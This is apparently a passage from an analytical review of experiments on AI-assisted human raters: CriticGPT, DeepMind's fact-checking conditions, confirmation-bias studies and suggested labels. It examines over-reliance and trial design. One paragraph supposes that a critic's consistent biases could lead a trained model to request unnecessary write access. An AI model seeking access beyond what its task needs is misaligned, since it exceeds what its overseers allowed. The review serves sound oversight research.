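How much selection could explain depends on f, the share of answers that the critic flagged, which the paper does not report. Without critiques, raters judged 6% of all the answers poor. The rate among flagged answers would therefore be at most 6% / f, which it would reach if all the poor answers were flagged. Exposure must account for at least 24% − 6% / f.

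| Share of answers flagged (f) | Highest possible rate of poor ratings among flagged answers, without critiques | Smallest possible exposure effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 0 points |
| 50% | 12% | 12 points |
| 80% | 7.5% | 16.5 points |
| 100% | 6% | 18 points |

Selection could explain little of the gap if the critic flagged nearly every answer, but all of it if the critic flagged only a quarter. The version used here had no search step, and McAleese and colleagues describe it as more conservative, so f may well have been low. The two groups also answered different questions, although the calculation assumes they answered the same one. The contractors with critiques reported whether the critique had found a serious problem, which may have encouraged them to say yes, while the others just rated the answer again.

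A randomised version would start with a random sample of "flawless" answers and have the critic write about all of them. The experimenter would record which answers the critic flagged, then flip a coin for each new rater to decide whether they see the critic's output. Both groups would get the same mix of flagged and unflagged answers and use the same rating scale. Suppose raters judged 24% of the flagged answers poor with the critique and 14% without it. The exposure effect on flagged answers would be 10 percentage points. If raters also judged 2% of the unflagged answers poor without the critique, selection would account for the 12-point difference between flagged and unflagged answers rated without it.

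Raters who see that the critic found nothing wrong with an answer may relax and miss real problems. Comparing their ratings of unflagged answers with those of raters who don't see the critic's verdict would show whether this happens. Someone would also have to check independently whether the downgraded answers really were poor, because the 24% figure is based only on what the contractors reported.

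The comparison mixes the effect of selecting answers with the effect of showing a critique, but this is not a problem for a developer who only wants to clean up old data, because selection is part of what makes the critic useful. Reviewing flagged answers with the critique led to a reported problem about once in four reviews, compared with about once in seventeen when unselected answers were rated again. But these figures do not measure how much a critique would change the ratings if raters saw one with every answer.

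### Choosing the program that passes

The experiment closest to preference rating appears only in the appendix of the CriticGPT paper. The team used difficult problems like those in programming competitions, where automatic tests decide whether a program is correct. For each problem, they paired a program that passed with one that failed, both written by ChatGPT, and sampled a critique of each. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which program was correct and could not run the code.

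In this experiment, the rater makes a choice and tests supply a reference that does not depend on anyone's opinion, whereas OpenAI's abandoned 2022 comparison experiment had only the majority view of unassisted raters as its reference. McAleese and colleagues call the results "broadly negative". Contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques made only a small, statistically insignificant difference. The paper reports neither an interval for that difference nor how contractors were divided between conditions, so a modest benefit remains possible.

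The critics could not spot the bugs in the failing programs. The researchers suspect an imbalance in computing effort. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to get passing solutions to problems this hard, but each program got only one critique, from an early critic without the search step.

Critiques of both programs can even hurt. Suppose the critic objects to the failing program with probability d and to the passing one with probability h, independently. A rater follows the critic whenever it objects to only one of the two, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right with probability a. The rater's accuracy is then

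d(1 − h) + a × [dh + (1 − d)(1 − h)].

Critiques can make raters slightly less accurate even when the critic objects to bad programs more often than to good ones. For example, say the critic objects to 40% of bad programs and 30% of good ones, and raters comparing a good program with a bad one are right 65% of the time without critiques. If they trust the critic whenever it objects to only one program, and otherwise judge for themselves, their accuracy falls to about 63%, because those objections are right only 61% of the time. Raters who check the objections can do better, but checking is hard in 20 minutes without running the code.

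When raters follow a critic, its errors can also do more damage to training than ordinary human mistakes. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. If 10% of ratings flip by accident, a 60% preference for the better answer shrinks to 58%, and a reward model will still favour that answer. But if a critic regularly complains about code that opens files only for reading, raters who trust the critic will penalise such code every time, and the trained model may learn to request unnecessary write access. OpenAI says that trainers do sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing problems that the critic invented.

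### Newer critics and later trials

OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was starting to use models like CriticGPT in its rating work. Eighteen months later, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that CriticGPT was meant for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Trębacz had helped build CriticGPT. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can search an entire code base and run programs. The team deliberately let it miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time.

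Human graders found that the newer reviewer made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments, and programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. These results are encouraging about the quality of the comments, but they do not show the effect of seeing them, because nobody withheld comments from a random group. Some of these programmers might have found the problem anyway. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee of safety. The randomised design would measure this risk through its unflagged answers.

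Two other companies have run trials of AI-assisted code review, but neither assigned reviewers to work with or without critiques:

- **Code changes.** *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a 30-day trial at the company Tata 1mg. A third of proposed code changes received an AI review, and the rest formed two control groups, which helps show how much groups differ by chance. The trial measured reviewing time. Because it allocated changes instead of people, the same reviewer could work with and without AI help, so carryover was possible.
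- **Suggested repairs.** *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports two randomised trials at Meta. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written repairs, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when the team collapsed the repairs on the reviewers' screens.

Programmers who used a large system at Meta had opted in. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) states that this was not a randomised experiment and reports adoption rather than causal effects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (May 2026) still called for controlled experiments on whether reviewers verify AI output before acting on it.

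Scientific peer review has produced larger randomised trials. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes one at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, where organisers randomly chose which reviews of submitted papers would receive AI feedback. The feedback concerned the review, not the paper, and arrived about an hour after the reviewer had submitted it. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27% of reviewers then updated their reviews, which grew by 80 words and which judges found more informative. Since reviewers in both groups had already submitted a first version, the trial resembles re-rating with a control group. It can separate the effect of feedback from the effect of having time to revise, but it does not measure the effect of seeing AI comments from the start.

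*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes how the organisers of the ICML conference in 2026 randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on using language models and 912 to a permissive one. Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, the researchers could compare scores within papers, much as Saunders and colleagues compared ratings within answers. But the permissive policy only allowed reviewers to use a model. They could choose not to, or put their own questions to it, so they did not all see the same critique. Only people willing to work under either policy took part, and the researchers note that these participants did not represent all reviewers. The same design would estimate the exposure effect on preference ratings if raters compared pairs of answers and were randomised to see a fixed critique or none.

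## Google DeepMind's fact-checking study: separate raters for ten kinds of assistance

Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, which Jain, Bridgers and colleagues published in October 2025 and have since revised, is the fullest example of assignment by rater. Each rater worked in one of ten conditions, nine with some form of AI help and one without. Raters judged single sentences instead of choosing between two answers. Bridgers explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight* (2024) that the team picked fact-checking partly because truth is arguably more objective than preference or quality.

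### What the raters judged and what the AI showed them

The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical case, the answer explains why some lakes are green, and the rater decides whether phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Raters could search the web. For the analysis, the team reduced the answer options to "accurate" and "inaccurate" and counted "can't confidently assess" as an error. Three trained fact-checkers had rated every sentence, and their majority vote was the reference label.

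The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, that the team trained for the job. It could show a rater five things:

- **Search results:** the AI's queries, with links and snippets from the pages it found.
- **Evidence:** the word-for-word quotes it selected from those pages. Raters who saw evidence always saw the search results too.
- **Reasoning:** a list of the factual claims in the sentence, with an explanation of whether each one holds.
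- **Judgement:** the AI's verdict on the sentence.
- **Confidence:** the share of the AI's repeated runs that reached the same verdict, from 50% to 100%.

For a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries, the evidence included one quote that adults need 40 mg a day and another that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. The reasoning led to the conclusion that strawberries are a good source, the judgement was "accurate" and the confidence was 95%. The critiques in OpenAI's studies listed flaws, but this assistant could also tell a rater that a sentence was accurate.

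### How the team divided the raters

The team recruited raters on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. In the first round, 475 people rated the whole set without help, which gave about five ratings per sentence. They were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI.

For the second round, the team kept the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. They divided the raters into non-overlapping groups, one per condition, with about 80 active raters in each. One group again worked without help, because accuracy might have changed since the first round as raters gained practice, or might vary with the time of day or week. All the comparisons below use this second unassisted group.

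The researchers spread people from the first round evenly across the slices, which balances experience with the task. But they do not mention assigning people at random, so the groups could still differ in other ways that affect accuracy. Even random assignment would leave some imbalance with 80 people in a group.

The team asked for 256 hours of rating in each condition and got 185 on average. Each rater could do up to three one-hour sessions, so people who disliked their condition could choose not to return. Every form of assistance slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them the most, so impatient raters may have been less likely to return to the assisted groups.

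The assisted groups differed from the unassisted group in two smaller ways. Their tutorial also warned them that the assistant made mistakes, and after every sentence they rated how helpful its output was. The exposure effect therefore includes any effect of the warnings and the extra question. A developer would probably include similar warnings, but their effect on over-reliance is unknown.

### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

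The main results cover the 280 of 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, so it was wrong often enough for the researchers to see whether raters followed its mistakes.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | ≈71% | 61.4% |
| Search results | 68.7% | ≈71–73% | ≈61–65% |
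| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | ≈79–81% | ≈61–65% |
| Judgement alone; evidence and reasoning; evidence, reasoning and confidence (three conditions) | ≈69–71% | ≈77–83% | ≈53–57% |
| Judgement and confidence | ≈68% | ≈78% | ≈53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 69.8% | ≈88% | ≈42% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence | ≈69–71% | ≈84–87% | ≈46% |
| Debate (two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts) | 64.9% | ≈69% | ≈58% |

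Jain and colleagues report the exact percentages. The approximate ones are calculated from their regression coefficients, which give changes in the logarithm of the odds of a correct rating. For evidence, reasoning and judgement together, the coefficient when the AI was wrong is −0.768. Unassisted raters had odds of 0.614/0.386 ≈ 1.59 on those sentences, so raters with this assistance had odds of 1.59 × e^−0.768 ≈ 0.74, an accuracy of about 42%. The column for sentences where the AI was right follows from the other two columns, assuming that raters covered all the sentences about equally.

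Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgement were 2.5 points more accurate overall than unassisted raters. They were about 17 points more accurate when the AI was right but 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. Bridgers had warned in the talk that an overall gain can hide this kind of harm.

Jain and colleagues measure the harm from over-reliance by comparing assisted and unassisted raters on the same sentences. Even unassisted raters were less accurate on sentences the AI got wrong (61%) than on those it got right (about 71%), presumably because the sentences it got wrong are harder for everyone. Comparing only assisted raters' accuracy on the two kinds of sentence would count this difference in difficulty as over-reliance.

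If q is the share of sentences that the AI gets right, the exposure effect on accuracy is

q × (effect when the AI is right) + (1 − q) × (effect when the AI is wrong).

With q = 0.605, the two large effects nearly cancel. If raters reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 87.7% of the time, as this one was on the full set, the gain would be just over 12 points, and if the assistant was right less than about 53% of the time, there would be a loss. The real gain on the full set would probably be smaller than 12 points, because unassisted raters already do better on easier sentences. But the formula explains why some fuller forms of assistance beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident, and why an average from one set of items may not hold for another.

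Search results with evidence was the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). The gain was six points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 11. A caption in the paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, which would reduce the gain to four points. The researchers also compared nine kinds of assistance with the same unassisted group. If none of them had any effect and the nine tests were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.023 about a fifth of the time. The finding that evidence improves accuracy is therefore fairly weak. The over-reliance on full reports is much better supported, with p-values below 0.001 for both conditions that showed evidence, reasoning and judgement together.

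### Why the form of assistance matters

Raters who saw only search results and quotes had evidence to consider but no answer to copy. The quote about 58.8 mg of vitamin C doesn't settle whether strawberries are a good source, so the rater has to compare it with the daily requirement. Once the screen also shows the verdict "accurate", the rater can agree without making that comparison. DeepMind's wider safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer.

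The AI's stated confidence was never above 62% on these 280 sentences, so raters had reason to treat its judgements as little better than chance. Yet when the AI was wrong, raters who saw both its judgement and its confidence were less accurate than unassisted raters (p = 0.042). They may have ignored the confidence figure, or treated even a weak recommendation as a reason to stop searching.

It's less clear which part of the assistance causes over-reliance. Jain and colleagues conclude that raters over-rely when they see a judgement together with something else, since neither the judgement alone nor the reasoning without a judgement led to a significant loss. But on the sentences the AI got wrong, at least one of those two conditions had a coefficient of −0.343, against −0.356 for judgement with confidence. These are practically the same size, and they fall on different sides of the significance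 threshold mostly by chance. Written reasoning can also reveal the AI's judgement without stating it.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found signs that explanations draw attention away from evidence. They gave 208 crowdworkers an AI's verdict on a claim and two source documents they could open. Participants named the documents as the most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. Everyone saw the verdict, so the experiment doesn't show what effect evidence has on its own. In pilot sessions, people who had to decide whether the claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction. Preference experiments might similarly find smaller effects when raters are asked "which answer is better?" than when they are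 asked "do you agree with the critic?"

When the AI was wrong, raters were slightly more accurate with evidence than without it. This is encouraging, but the estimate is too noisy to rule out a harm of several points, so finding no significant loss isn't enough to show that evidence does no harm. Debate also caused no significant loss in accuracy when the AI was wrong, but raters gained nothing from it when the AI was right. They had to read about twice as much text as in any other condition, and the team had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

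Offering raters a bonus for accuracy did not eliminate their over-reliance on the AI. In parallel groups, the team offered a bonus equal to raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and judgement still scored far lower, at about 40% by the same conversion. Overall, evidence raised accuracy by only 3.5 points among raters with a bonus, and the gain was no longer significant. More motivated raters may need less help, though the two assisted groups with a bonus worked a week later than the unassisted one.

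All these groups received output from the same AI, yet the effect on mistakes ranged from a loss of 19 points to perhaps a small gain. The effect of a critique therefore varies with what raters are shown, even for one critic model and one set of items. CriticGPT's reviews resemble the reasoning and judgement conditions because they assert a flaw and explain it. For the path check, an evidence-only version could show that the function returns a file from "/safedir_old" and leave the rater to decide whether that matters. Nobody knows whether this would reduce over-reliance in code as it seems to in fact-checking, but a developer could test it by giving each version to a separate group.

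### Combining people with the AI

The team also looked for the most accurate way to divide the work between the AI and human raters. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the raters' majority vote.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with evidence-assisted people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

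People rated only 15% of the sentences, so even a large improvement in their accuracy changes overall accuracy very little. Unassisted majorities were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences, about 11 points more often than the AI, which adds only about 1.6 points overall (11 × 0.15). The researchers chose the 62% threshold by looking at the same data, which probably inflates the measured accuracy of both combinations slightly.

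The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may not be due to evidence alone, because it comes from a weaker comparison than the one between the ten groups. The unassisted ratings come from the first round, and the assisted ratings come from a later experiment. The team opened that experiment to everyone who had taken part before, because it needed enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote. The assisted group therefore also had more practice and slightly more votes per sentence. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may partly explain the group's high accuracy.

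### When the raters had practised

By the third round, raters had become much better at the task. Without help, individual raters judged 82.7% of the full set correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining the AI with the majority vote of unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy, and combining it with the majority vote of raters who saw evidence gave 90.5%. This comparison is fairer because both groups come from the same round, and it puts the gain from evidence at 0.2 points instead of 2.

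Some assistance now made raters less accurate. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unassisted raters were right 74.1% of the time, while those who saw the full report with judgement and confidence were right 70.0% of the time (p = 0.004). In the second round, the same kind of report had been associated with a small, non-significant gain. Accuracy with the report was about 70% in both rounds, but unassisted accuracy rose by nearly seven points, so the effect of seeing the report went from positive to negative. Perhaps raters who see a verdict don't use the skill they have acquired.

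The result for the evidence condition is less clear. Jain and colleagues write that assistance no longer provided an additional benefit, citing a test of majority votes on the sentences with confidence of 70% or lower (p = 0.647). The coefficient in that test is 0.084 with a standard error of 0.183, giving a 95% interval of about −0.27 to 0.44. That interval includes 0.308, the second round's coefficient for individual ratings. The benefit may have vanished, or it may have persisted undetected in the third round.

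The p-value for the harmful report may be somewhat too small because the third-round regression accounts for differences between conversations but not between raters, each of whom could contribute up to 28 ratings.

An experiment with newcomers estimates the effect of critiques only on newcomers. Rating AI answers is often a long-term job, and a critique that helps raters in their first week may mislead them in their third month. Even a perfectly randomised experiment would miss this change if run only once. A developer could keep a small random group without critiques and estimate the effect again as raters gain experience, provided that the group has had similar practice to the other raters.

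But the three rounds cannot show that practice caused the change, because nobody randomised how much practice raters got. The raters who came back may have been the ones who liked the task or were good at it. Some had also worked with assistance before, so even the unassisted group in the third round may have used what they learned from it. OpenAI's 2022 study has the same problem.

Other experiments suggest that past assistance can make people worse at working alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved arithmetic and reading problems with an AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They then performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people who discussed news items with a chatbot over a month.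 The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they used it, but by the fourth week their unassisted accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. Since all 67 used the chatbot, some of that fall could reflect fading interest.

DeepMind's unassisted raters improved, so either practice outweighed any such dependence or the better raters were the ones who returned. If dependence did weaken an unassisted group, the experiment would overstate the benefit of assistance. A developer could separate these explanations by randomly assigning new raters to practise with the assistant, practise without it or not practise at all. Half of each group would then rate new items with assistance and half without. Comparing the exposure effect across the groups would show whether experience with the task or with the assistant changes how much the assistance helps.

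## Two studies in which assistance changed raters without clear gains in accuracy

DeepMind's raters could often judge a sentence with common sense and a web search. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose harder material. Most people can only guess at the answers to their questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. A shorter version, also called *Confirmation Bias* (2026), appeared at the AI conference AAAI. The study is part of research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

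### Good judgement or deference

Recchia and colleagues started from an encouraging result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). In that study, people answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others concerned long stories that people had only five minutes to read. People with the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone. They reported cross-examining the assistant and asking it for specific facts, which suggested that they had learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

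Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and counted the messages people sent. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. In a replication with a stronger model, the gap was wider (3.6 messages against 5.8). The researchers suggest that part of the benefit may come from people following a simple rule of answering the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accepting the AI's answer.

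A little algebra shows how well this rule can do. Let k be the share of questions that people think they know and r their accuracy on those. Let m₁ be the AI's accuracy on the same questions and m₂ its accuracy on the rest. Then

- accuracy with the rule is k × r + (1 − k) × m₂
- accuracy of the AI alone is k × m₁ + (1 − k) × m₂
- the advantage over the AI is k × (r − m₁).

Suppose people know 40% of the questions and get 95% of those right. They guess among four options on the rest, so alone they score 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 25% = 53%. The table shows their score with the rule, for an AI that is equally accurate on both kinds of question.

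| AI alone | Person using the rule | Advantage over the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | +12 points |
| 85% | 89% | +4 points |
| 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 97.4% | −1.6 points |

In the first row, the person and the AI together do better than either alone, even though the person has not evaluated anything the AI wrote. The advantage comes entirely from questions where people know something the AI doesn't, so it shrinks as the AI improves and eventually becomes a small loss. On the other questions, the person repeats every mistake the AI makes. Oversight matters most on those questions, and they become more common as the tasks get harder.

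A trial that randomly assigned raters to separate groups would correctly measure the rise in accuracy from 53% to 77% with the AI in the first row, but it would not show whether deference or good judgement produced the rise. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right, as Jain and colleagues did, separates the two only on questions that raters can't answer themselves.

The evidence that people used the rule is indirect. People probably send more messages about harder questions, which they also get wrong more often, so the message counts don't show how anyone decided. The rule also can't explain the gains on the story questions, because nobody knew those answers beforehand. The number of messages had no relation to accuracy on those questions, and Recchia and colleagues accept that something else must explain the gains.

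### Chatting with an AI that is right three times in four

Their first experiment took away the advantage of prior knowledge. They recruited 192 raters on Prolific and gave each one four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The AI was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. It had answered exactly three of each rater's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Raters knew only that it was right most of the time.

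Every rater first gave a probability for each answer without help. Half of them, chosen at random, then read two arguments by the AI, one for each answer. Everyone then chatted with the AI for as long as they liked, without using the web, and gave final probabilities. The researchers separately randomised who heard about a possible £6 bonus, but hearing about it had no significant effect.

| | Accuracy |
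|---|---|
| First guess, before any help | 55% |
| After chatting with the AI | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and chatting with the AI | 73% |
| AI alone | 75% |

Chatting with the AI clearly changed raters' answers, mostly for the better. But the two groups combined reached only 71% accuracy, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's original answer (p = 0.007).

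The transcripts include 192 cases, one per rater, in which the AI had got the question wrong. Raters reached the right answer in 72 of them (37.5%). Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the AI was right. The 72 successes overstate raters' scepticism, because in 20 of them the AI switched to the correct answer during the chat and argued for it, so the rater could have succeeded by agreeing. In 40 others, raters caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Catching contradictions would not work on an AI that is consistently wrong.

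It's unclear whether the paired arguments helped. The two groups' improvements did not differ significantly in a direct comparison (p = 0.43), although only the group without the arguments scored significantly below the AI. The arguments did make raters move less towards the AI's original answer, and raters who saw them were more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong (p < 0.001). Those are only a quarter of the questions, so even a large gain on them adds little to the total. The analysis of those questions was exploratory, and a debate format gave no overall benefit in DeepMind's study, so the result needs a replication.

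### Twenty minutes of research

The first experiment, with four questions and a chat window, did not closely resemble careful checking. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through the same 48 questions over several weeks at $17.50 each. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had answered 36 of them correctly.

In one question, raters judged which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed only in whether they used "klaku" or "krixa". Each rater gave a first probability and then read an answer in which GPT-4 chose "klaku" and explained that "krixa" means "scream". The control group saw only this answer. The intervention group also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check it, such as what "klaku" means exactly. After reading, raters gave a second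 probability, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web, without using other AI systems, and gave a third.

The researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups, in two waves. For the second wave, they added a bonus of $15 per correct answer and changed some instructions. The table gives raters' confidence in the correct answer as log-odds, where 0 means 50% and 1.31 means about 79%.

| | Answer only | Answer and research questions | p-value |
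|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, both waves | 74% | 73% | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, first wave (67 people) | 74% | 72% | 0.027 |
| Accuracy, second wave (39 people) | 74% | 75% | 0.54 |
| Final log-odds of the correct answer | 1.31 | 1.15 | 0.13 |
| Rise in log-odds since the first rating | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The reported spreads imply a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +1 points for the overall difference in accuracy. This null result is informative because the team planned the experiment to detect a gain of about eight points, and the interval rules out a gain that large. However, the interval accounts for chance differences between raters, not between questions, and only 12 of the questions had a wrong AI answer. Other questions or better guidance could give a different result.

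The guidance could have been better. Experts in each subject judged that only 39% of the research questions for those 12 items would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

The evidence of harm in the first wave is weak because it comes from an exploratory split and the harm did not recur. A planned secondary analysis also found that confidence in the correct answer rose less in the intervention group (p = 0.010). However, its statistical model allows raters to differ in general confidence but not in how much their confidence changes, so it treats each rater's 48 changes as more independent than they are. The last row of the table uses one average per rater, so its p-value of 0.09 is safer to rely on.

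### Growing more confident in a wrong answer

Research made raters in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, including when the answer was wrong. Confidence rose less for wrong answers, so checking had some value, but the research questions did not make raters any more sceptical of them. Raters' written explanations suggest that when they found nothing that contradicted the AI, they took this as support for it. One rater, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

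That reasoning isn't foolish in a single case. Suppose a rater gives the AI's answer a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the rater finds no contradiction, the probability that the AI is right should rise to

(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60) ≈ 83%.

If the rater does find one, confidence should fall to about 27%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should drop from 75% to about 60% (0.60 × 83% + 0.40 × 27%). People who weigh evidence correctly will sometimes become surer of a wrong answer, but on average they should become less sure. Recchia and colleagues' raters became surer on average, which suggests that something went wrong.

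They attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The web pages about these 12 questions may have been misleading, so that even people who had never seen GPT-4's answer would have drifted towards the same mistake. Raters may also have had too little confidence in the answer when they first read it, and later moved closer to the AI's known accuracy. To test whether the web pages were responsible, the researchers would need to randomly assign some people to do the same research without seeing the answer, and track their confidence in the option GPT-4 chose.

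### A control group that also sees the AI's answer

In the second experiment everybody saw GPT-4's answer. Write a for that answer, g for the research questions, and Y for the final rating. The comparison between the groups estimates

E[Y(a + g) − Y(a)],

the effect of adding the research questions. It gives no estimate of E[Y(a) − Y(0)], the effect of showing the answer in the first place. Suppose that people doing their own research would reach 80%, and that seeing the AI's answer pulls them down to 74%. If the research questions then make no difference, both groups score 74% and the experiment finds no effect, even though the AI's answer has cost six points. The rise from the first rating to the last can't fill the gap either, because it mixes the effect of the answer with the effect of 20 minutes on the web.

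An experiment on critiques needs a control group that sees the AI answers without the critique, because raters have to read two answers to compare them. In that respect, Recchia and colleagues chose the right control for their guidelines. An experiment on whether to consult the AI at all needs a group that never sees its answer.

Their control group is also hard to beat. In several earlier experiments on AI debate, the comparison group had an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Anyone who always trusted that adviser would score 50%, so other methods could easily do better. Here the AI argued for the answer it favoured, which is called open consultancy, and anyone who always trusted it would score 75%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published oversight method that had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

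The researchers did recruit ten people who worked without any AI, but did not assign them at random. These ten averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, though with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answer, while two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of the 106. The standard deviation was 12 points without the AI and 4 to 6 points with it. If seeing the answer caused this difference, it pulled both strong and weak raters towards the AI's own 75%, which would not show up in the average.

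### Labels without a right answer

Unlike the law questions, much preference data has no correct answers, because sensible people can disagree about which of two poems or two pieces of advice is better. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the closest experiment on subjective material, in which people labelled excerpts from conversations where New Yorkers discussed the pandemic and their decisions about vaccines.

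Raters could choose as many as applied from a list of 20 labels, which covered topics such as the influence of family or a wish to get back to normal. In one excerpt, a speaker praises a local organisation for its children's activities and for helping people get jobs. The AI suggested the label "Employers", which the instructions define as an employer influencing someone's health decisions. A rater might reasonably accept or reject that suggestion.

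Each rater worked in one condition only and judged about 20 excerpts. Five raters judged each of the 200 excerpts in every condition:

- no suggestions
- GPT-4's labels listed under the excerpt as "Suggested tags"
- the same list, described as coming from AI
- the same labels already highlighted on the form.

The researchers repeated the second condition with labels from another model, Llama 3.1, and ran a smaller comparison on conversations from Boston. They report 410 raters and over 7,000 judgements in total, but the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350 raters. They registered their plans in advance but do not describe how they allocated people to conditions, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. However, the differences are so large that the allocation is unlikely to explain them.

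| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 raters also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all 5 raters chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66–79 |

Telling people that the labels came from AI made little difference. Highlighting the labels on the form had the strongest effect on unanimity. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about New Yorkers. Without suggestions, a majority of raters found "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for a health decision. With the text suggestions, a majority found it in 19, and it tied for second most common.

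Schroeder and colleagues predicted that suggestions would save time, but assisted raters were slower. This may be because only they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. In a different task, *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that experts adopted an AI's extractions 60% of the time and spent 25% less time on extraction, so the effect on speed varies.

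Assisted raters also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They did no better or worse on check questions with obvious answers, but those questions would catch only raters who were hardly reading. Recchia and colleagues' raters grew more confident in wrong answers too, so a rise in confidence is poor evidence that assistance has helped.

A suggested label gives the rater a finished answer, much like the bare judgement in DeepMind's study, and accepting the label takes one click. A critique instead gives a reason, and the rater still has to decide how much that reason matters. This could make critiques easier to resist or more persuasive, and the experiment can't show which.

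### What an experimenter can still measure

Even without a reference answer, the average shift in ratings shows a developer how critiques would change the training data. But the experimenter has to measure the shift in support for the criticised answer. Suppose critiques attack answer A on half the pairs, where support for A falls from 60% to 45%, and answer B on the other half, where support for A rises from 40% to 55%. Over all pairs, support for A is 50% with and without critiques, so there seems to be no effect. Yet support for the criticised answer falls from 60% to 45% in both halves.

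**Agreement between raters**, which can rise while accuracy falls, is no more reliable when there is no right answer. Take pairs of answers that are true toss-ups, so that each rater independently picks A half the time and two raters agree on 50% of pairs. Now show everyone the same critique of each pair, attacking A on half the pairs and B on the rest, and let half the raters simply follow it. On every pair, 75% of raters now choose the answer that the critique favours, and two raters agree

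0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of the time. Nobody has learned anything about the answers. Statistics that correct for chance agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, don't solve the problem. Across all pairs A and B remain equally popular, so chance agreement is still 50%, and alpha rises from 0 to (0.625 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.25.

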